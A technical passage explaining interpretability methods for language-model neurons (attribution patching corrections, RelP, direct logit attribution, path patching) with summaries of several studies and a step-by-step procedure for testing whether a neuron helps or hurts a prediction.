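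The reliability score is a useful but imprecise warning. Among 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of those with errors above 50%. But it flagged 40% of all the estimates, and only about a third of those flagged had errors that large.

Correcting neurons one at a time also takes too long to be worthwhile. In a test by Zhang and colleagues on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, one second-derivative calculation took about as long as 15 exact patches. Zhang and Wang instead calculate the corrections for all components together, which takes about three times as long as plain attribution patching. But because all the activations change at once, each component's correction also includes its interactions with the others, which activation patching of a single neuron would leave out.

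### Correcting from a few exact patches

Zhang and colleagues use exact patches to correct the estimates for neurons they don't patch. Their method, GUIDED-AP, relies on the fact that on a single prompt the errors of many neurons have the same sign. For one layer and one prompt, it works as follows:

1. Estimate every neuron's contribution by attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups and patch eight random neurons from each.
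3. For these 64 neurons, subtract the estimate from the exact result and take the median difference.
4. Patch the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Keep the exact results for all 256 patched neurons, and add the median difference to the estimates of the rest.

For example, if most estimates are too high by about 0.002, the method lowers the estimates for all unpatched neurons by 0.002. It uses the median error because a few neurons have very large errors that would distort the mean.

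The sample in step 2 has to represent ordinary neurons. As a check, Zhang and colleagues instead took the median from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates. This made the error on two of the three tasks nearly twice as large as with no shift, because those neurons have different errors from the rest.

They compared several methods on 30 prompts per task, in three layers of Gemma-2-9B with 14,336 neurons each. The tasks were IOI, factual completion and subject-verb agreement, and the measure was the logit difference between the correct token and its competitor. The error in the table is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true effects:

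| Method | IOI | Facts | Agreement | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 1.40% | 0.3 |
| Plus exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 1.73% | 0.91% | 1.3–2.6 |
| AtP* plus exact patches | 1.29% | 1.72% | 0.90% | 2.6–3.5 |
| Second-order correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 1.76% | 1.03% | 19 |
| Integrated gradients for 256 neurons, 8 points | 1.31% | 1.76% | 0.92% | 146–147 |
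| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 0.72% | 1.3–2.7 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53–125 |

Plain attribution patching is accurate by this measure. The more elaborate gradient methods improve on it only a little, because they correct 256 neurons while most of the error on IOI and factual completion is spread over the other 14,080. They are also slow; integrated gradients for 256 neurons took longer than exactly patching all 14,336. GUIDED-AP does better because it changes every estimate, and the advantage held in larger models. In Qwen3-32B, which has 25,600 neurons per layer, its average error was 14–18% lower than the error from spending the same time exactly patching the neurons with the largest estimates.

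A low total error doesn't guarantee correct signs. Neurons with large effects dominate the total, so estimating +0.001 for a true contribution of −0.001 hardly changes it. The common shift can correct a wrong sign or make a correct one wrong, depending on whether the neuron's own error is close to the median. Wrong signs would matter most when counting how many neurons help and how many hurt.

Zhang and colleagues also applied corrections learned on one set of prompts to another set, using attention heads. This reduced the error in the heads' estimated average effects by 75–79% on factual completion, but increased it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. They had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts may not have been typical. A correction learned on other prompts therefore needs checking before anyone relies on the signs it gives.

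### RelP and small circuits of neurons

RelP, short for relevance patching, changes the gradient itself. The model runs forward as usual, but during the backward pass RelP treats some quantities as constants. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied it to the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B with these rules:

| Operation | What RelP holds constant | What the gradient then leaves out |
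|---|---|---|
| Normalization, x / scale | The scale | Effects through a change in scale |
| Gate function, x × σ(x) | σ(x), a number between 0 and 1 | Gates opening or closing |
| Attention | The attention weights | Changes in where later heads attend |

RelP also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations, as a gated neuron does. These rules keep the total of the neurons' scores the same from one layer to the next. As in attribution patching, a neuron's score is its change in activation multiplied by the modified gradient. For a last-layer neuron with a baseline of zero, RelP gives the same score as DLA, because the scale is frozen and no gate or attention head comes after the neuron.

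Arora and colleagues used the scores to look for circuits, small sets of components that are enough to produce a behaviour. For each of four kinds of sentence, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the top-ranked ones on 40 others. In a pair such as "The parents" and its counterfactual, "The parent", the correct token after "The parents" is "are" and the distractor is "is". To test each circuit in the original model, they replaced the activations of all neurons outside it with their averages and measured how much of the normal logit difference remained. They then replaced only the activations inside the circuit, which should remove that difference.

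About 200 neurons, counting each neuron separately at each token position, were enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests. The number was similar for sparse autoencoder features. Integrated gradients with ten backward passes needed more neurons than RelP did with one.

Circuit size also depended on the choice of unit. With integrated gradients, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of individual entries of MLP output vectors. Much of the earlier work used those entries as its "neurons", which helps explain why it found large neuron circuits.

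These results are good evidence that RelP finds the neurons that matter for subject-verb agreement. The tests ran on the original model, so errors in the modified gradient would have shown up as poor circuits. But the tests measured whole sets of neurons, so they don't show that each neuron's RelP score has the right sign.

### What frozen gates and attention leave out

RelP doesn't solve the threshold problem. At an activation of 3 the later neuron's gate is open, and RelP keeps it open however far the first neuron's activation falls. Its estimate is therefore still +0.3, although the true contribution is −0.5. RelP also errs when a later neuron is inactive on the clean prompt and would fire only after the patch, because it freezes that neuron's gate closed and leaves out its effect. It can miss a dormant backup component for the same reason.

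Halving the gradient can also give the estimate the wrong sign. Suppose the later neuron in the original reversal example is gated and multiplies two numbers, and the first neuron changes only one of them. The first neuron's direct contribution is −0.9 and its true indirect contribution is +1.2, for a total of +0.3. RelP halves the indirect part to +0.6, which makes the total −0.3. Halving is exact when both numbers are proportional to the first neuron's activation, because their product then grows with the square of that activation and the ordinary gradient overestimates the effect of removing the neuron by a factor of two.

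RelP freezes attention weights, so its scores omit the main effect of any neuron that works mainly by redirecting a later attention head. If a neuron causes a head to copy "John" instead of "Mary", the change in attention adds nothing to the neuron's RelP score, even though the neuron raises the distractor. RelP also freezes normalization scales, which leaves out most of the effect of GPT-2's entropy neurons. Ordinary attribution patching includes both kinds of effect, but its linear estimate of them can be poor. Studies that use gradient scores only to shortlist neurons don't rely on the signs of those scores, because they patch the shortlisted neurons exactly, but they still miss any neuron whose score is wrongly near zero.

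## How have studies reconciled the two measurements?

Researchers can compare a neuron's direct and total effects only if they measure both on the same prompts, with the same replacement activation and output metric. They can then freeze or release later components to find which ones produce the indirect effect. Four studies have each done part of this for neurons, attention heads or whole layers.

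### Matching the baselines

In the reversal example, the invented neuron directly lowers the margin by 0.3 per unit of activation, and a later neuron that responds to it raises the margin by 0.4 per unit. The first neuron's activation is 3 on the Colosseum prompt and 5 on the Louvre prompt. Its contributions on the Colosseum prompt are:

| Replacement activation | Direct | Total | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
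| 0 | −0.9 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| 5 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The later neuron reverses the sign in both rows. But DLA normally uses a baseline of zero and patching uses the counterfactual activation, so a researcher who ran both methods as usual would get −0.9 from DLA and −0.2 from patching. Both values are negative, so the researcher would miss the reversal. Subtracting the DLA value from the patching value would also give an indirect effect of +0.7, when the true value is +1.2 for the zero baseline and −0.8 for the counterfactual one.

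### Path patching and the release of later components

Path patching changes what a component sends along one chosen path and leaves all other paths as they were. It comes from the research that identified the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. To measure a neuron's direct effect:

1. Run the clean prompt and record the margin and the output of every head and MLP.
2. Run the counterfactual prompt and record the neuron's activation.
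3. Run the clean prompt again with the counterfactual activation, while holding every later head and MLP at its clean output.
4. Normalize and unembed the final stream, then subtract the new margin from the clean one.

For a neuron at the last token, the researcher can do step 3 without another run by swapping the neuron's output in the recorded final residual stream. The result equals DLA with the counterfactual activation as its baseline if the researcher freezes the normalization scale. If the researcher recomputes the scale, the result also includes the neuron's effect on it.

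If the direct and total effects have opposite signs, the next step is to release the later components one at a time. Suppose that in the reversal example, with a baseline of zero, the last MLP also responds to both neurons. Its response to the first neuron adds 0.1 to that neuron's contribution, and its response to the later neuron takes away 0.2.

| Later components that recompute | First neuron's contribution |
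|---|---|
| None | −0.9 |
| Later neuron only | +0.3 |
| Last MLP only | −0.8 |
| Both | +0.2 |

The effect changes sign when the later neuron alone recomputes, but not when the last MLP alone does. The two changes, +1.2 and +0.1, add up to 0.2 more than the full indirect effect of +1.1. The difference comes from the path through the later neuron and then the last MLP, because that path carries a change only when both recompute.

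A researcher can also do the opposite and hold one component at its clean output while everything else recomputes. This tests whether the sign reversal depends on that component, whereas releasing it tests whether it can cause the reversal by itself. If two later components can each cause the reversal, releasing either one is enough to reverse the sign, but holding only one doesn't prevent the reversal.

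GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and a neuron in the sixth has 78 heads and MLPs in the layers after it. One ordinary patched run narrows these down by showing which ones changed their direct contributions to the margin. A large change doesn't prove that a component responded to the neuron itself, since it may have responded to another component in between.

### Does the projection match the path-patched effect?

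In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) compared vocabulary projections with path patching for individual neurons. They ran GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Every two-digit year above 32 is correct, and the others are distractors. They therefore measured the total probability of the correct years minus that of the wrong years, which averaged 81.7 percentage points. They took the replacement activations from the same prompts with the start year changed to end in 01, which makes almost any end year correct.

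They path-patched each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10, the second-to-last MLP, directly to the logits. Most had almost no effect. For the neurons with the largest effects, they also projected the output weights onto the vocabulary and multiplied the scores by the activations, as in DLA but without the normalization scale. For the top three neurons, and for the top ten as a group, the two methods gave essentially the same pattern across start years and end years, but with different magnitudes.

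The two results didn't have to match, because the projection uses a baseline of zero and path patching used the activation on the "01" prompt. They would have had opposite signs for any neuron that was more strongly active on the "01" prompt, so the match suggests that such neurons were probably rare in this group. Patching the ten neurons together also gave the same result as adding their separate effects, so the normalization caused little interaction between them. The match supports the projection as a measure of direct effects, though Hanna and colleagues compared the methods only for neurons whose direct effects were large. Because both methods measure only direct effects, the match isn't evidence about how the last layer responds to these neurons.

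The experiment also shows why a neuron's push towards a distractor needs to be judged together with the effects of other neurons in the same MLP. A neuron's activation only scales its fixed scores, so no single neuron can favour exactly the years after the start year on every prompt. For example, a neuron that always raises the years after 50 would raise 51 to 70 as well as the correct years on a prompt that starts in 1770. The contributions of the top ten neurons add up to a rough version of the right pattern, and those of the top 100 or 200 add up to a sharper one. Other neurons can therefore offset a push towards wrong years without responding to it.

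### Components that act mainly through later ones

Hanna and colleagues also compared direct and indirect effects for whole MLP layers, with the same prompts, replacements and metric. The table gives the fall in performance when they patched each kind of path:

| Layer | Direct path to the logits | Paths through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

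All these effects are positive, so later MLPs didn't reverse the sign for any of the three layers. The two columns needn't add up to the total effect, because probabilities don't change linearly with the logits and the second column leaves out paths through later heads. The comparison still explains why MLP 8 clearly matters even though its output, projected onto the vocabulary, doesn't favour the years after the start year. Most of the layer's effect passes through later MLPs, which the projection leaves out.

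The attention heads in this circuit raise a distractor but are still useful. Their outputs raise the start year, a wrong answer, more than any other token in the vocabulary. Hanna and colleagues interpret this as the way the heads pass the start year to the MLPs, which then raise the years after it. The alternative circuits they tested without any of these heads performed very poorly. A researcher who had only the projection would probably have classed the heads as harmful.

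The separation is even clearer in Poonia and Jain's persona experiment, where MLP layers 1 to 3 had large total effects but no direct effect. They chose questions that the model answered correctly under one persona and incorrectly under another, and inserted MLP outputs from the correct run into the incorrect one. They isolated a layer's direct effect by swapping its output in the residual stream just before the final normalization, which is path patching straight to the logits.

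Patching the first of these layers at the persona token alone had nearly the same effect as patching it at every token. From that position, the effect can reach the last token only through attention heads. Poonia and Jain looked for those heads and found several in the middle layers that attended more to personas defined by race. This attention fell when they replaced the early MLP outputs with those from personas such as "good student". A path from the early MLPs through these heads is therefore plausible. To measure how much of the effect takes that path, they would have had to repeat the patch with the heads held fixed.

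Their metric is the correct option's logit minus the average logit of all four options. This equals three quarters of the correct option's average margin over the three wrong options, so a layer can score well by lowering the wrong options' logits without raising the correct one's.

### Holding one later head fixed

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) held individual heads fixed to find the path that each neuron's effect takes. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. After "The key to the cabinet", the correct token is "is" and the distractor is "are". For a neuron at the subject, they:

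1. replaced its activation with its value for "The keys to the cabinet" and measured the change in the margin;
2. repeated the patch while fixing what one later head copies from the subject to the last token;
3. attributed the difference between the two results to the path through that head.

For example, if a patch lowers the margin by 0.5 normally but by 0.1 with the head fixed, 0.4 of the 0.5 drop passes through the head. For each neuron after the head, the researchers patched the head and then restored the neuron's original activation, which shows how much of the head's effect passes through that neuron.

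Yao and colleagues repeated this at several stages of training. The most important neurons acted mainly through head 7 in layer 15 early on, but mainly through head 7 in layer 13 by the end. Over the same period, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.0% after 2,000 steps to 94.8% at the end. A neuron's effect can therefore depend on different later components in two versions of a model that behave almost alike.

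They also tested how much later MLPs affect the ranking of neurons. They scored every neuron with RelP, the modified gradient method, once with gradients flowing through later MLPs and once with those gradients blocked. The blocked version, which they call direct, still includes paths through later attention heads, so it doesn't isolate the direct effect as defined here. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. That overlap is still substantial, since two unrelated rankings would share fewer than ten of the top 1,024, but blocking the gradients matters much more for neurons further down the list.

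Changing the baseline from zero to activations from the other sentence made less difference. The top 50 neurons stayed in the same order, and 944 of the top 1,024 stayed on the list. But this was an agreement task with scores averaged over 400 sentence pairs, so changing the baseline could still reverse the sign of a neuron's score on a single prompt. The lists also ranked neurons from the most positive score down, so they don't show which neurons changed from helping to hurting when the later MLPs were left out.

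The final circuit has 18 neurons and one head, and both methods ranked all 18 neurons in the top 35. Eight of the neurons come after the head, in the last two layers, and some of these seem to oppose the correct verb form. Yao and colleagues removed redundant neurons from the circuit but kept strong opposing ones so that it would better represent the model's mechanism.

### Patching first and projecting afterwards

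*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) also combined the methods, using a gradient shortlist, then an exact intervention, then a vocabulary projection. It studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The distractor is "Madrid", the answer to the question without "not", and the correct answer is an alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris". Across eight models, 37 to 71% of originally correct answers stayed the same when the question was negated.

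For Gemma 3-12B, they used attribution patching to score 353,280 neurons by how much each neuron's response to "not" favoured the alternative over the original answer. They took the 256 with the highest average scores and intervened on them together at the last prompt token, using 1,540 new pairs of questions on which the model had given a suitable alternative. The table gives the average changes in the log-probabilities of the two answers:

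| Intervention on the 256 neurons | Original answer | Alternative | Alternative minus original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert their activations from the question without "not" | +4.05 | −2.47 | −6.52 |
| Double the change that "not" causes in their activations | −8.26 | −1.06 | +7.20 |

By direct logit attribution, the 256 neurons together contribute +6.52 to the margin. Inserting their old activations moved the margin 24.7% of the way back to its value on the original question. Doing the same with random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer moved it 0.1% on average, so the effect depends on which neurons are chosen.

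Doubling the change also favours the alternative, but mainly by suppressing the original answer. The alternative also becomes less probable, though its logit may not have fallen.

Yoon and colleagues then projected the neurons' outputs onto the vocabulary. In an example where the original answer was "Red" and the alternative was "Blue", the change in output promoted "Blue" and suppressed "Red", consistent with the intervention. The projection included a normalization step because Gemma 3 normalizes each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. With this normalization, changing one neuron also rescales what the other neurons in its layer add.

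The neurons tended to raise similar candidates within a category even when the original answer was different. If they raise "Paris" among capitals, they help when the negated question is about Spain, but they raise the distractor when it is about France. The models did repeat the original answer more often when it was also their most common answer to negated questions of that type.

In a further test, the researchers removed the average change that "not" causes in the residual stream at layer 24. On 612 pairs of factual questions, the model returned to its original answer 56.6% of the time. When they also held the selected later heads and neurons at their normal values for the negated question, the rate fell to 17.4%. Much of the effect of "not" therefore passes through these components, but the test did not separate the effect of the neurons from that of the heads.

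Yoon and colleagues patched the 256 neurons only as a set, so these experiments don't establish the sign of any single neuron's effect. They also didn't separate the set's direct and indirect effects, so later layers could account for part of the 6.52. The shortlist also depends on the subject matter. When the researchers chose 256 neurons for one type of question at a time, an average of only 21.5% were also in the general set.

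### A procedure for one suspected neuron

The following procedure combines these methods for a neuron that seems to raise a distractor:

1. Use DLA to calculate the neuron's contributions to the correct token and the distractor separately, as well as to the margin.
2. Choose a matched counterfactual prompt, patch the neuron in both directions and record both logits each time.
3. Recalculate DLA with the counterfactual activation as the baseline. To decide whether to delete the neuron, use zero for every measurement instead.
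4. Path-patch the neuron to the logits with the same replacement, and subtract the direct effect from the total to get the indirect effect.
5. If the direct and total effects have different signs, find the later components whose direct contributions changed most. Release each one alone, then hold each one while the others recompute.
6. Patch the neuron together with related ones, such as neurons in the same layer that promote the same tokens, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects.
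7. Repeat the patches with random neurons from the same layer. Most neurons do very little, so a stricter control uses neurons whose outputs change by a similar amount between the two prompts.
8. Repeat everything on new prompts, including some where the correct token and the distractor swap roles.

For a neuron at the last token, the first four steps take two unmodified runs and two patched runs per pair of prompts. Each release or hold in step 5 takes one more. The results permit different conclusions, where "direct" means the path-patched effect on the margin:

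| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| DLA with a baseline of zero is negative, but the direct effect with the counterfactual activation is positive | If DLA with the counterfactual activation is positive too, the baseline explains the difference. |
| DLA and the direct effect have different signs with the same replacement | The neuron's effect on the normalization scale outweighs its push on the two logits. |
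| Direct and total effects are both negative in both directions of patching | The neuron hurts on these prompts, compared with that replacement. It does so by raising the distractor only if its contribution to the distractor's logit is positive. |
| The direct effect is negative and the total is positive, and holding one later component makes the total negative | The neuron directly favours the distractor, but paths through that component outweigh this. |
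| The direct effect is negative and the total is positive, whichever single component is held | Later layers reverse the sign, through several components or through ones that can replace each other. |
| The direct effect is large and the total is close to zero | Later layers cancel the effect. Their contributions in the unmodified run show whether they do so by erasure or by compensation. |
| The total effect has different signs in the two directions of patching | The sign depends on what the rest of the model is processing, so neither result holds in general. |
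| The joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects | The neurons can partly replace each other, so patching one at a time understates their importance. |
| Random neurons with similar changes in output have similar effects | The result is no evidence that this neuron has a special role. |
| The sign changes on new prompts | The neuron doesn't help or hurt in general. If it always favours the same token, it helps when that token is correct and hurts when it is the distractor. |
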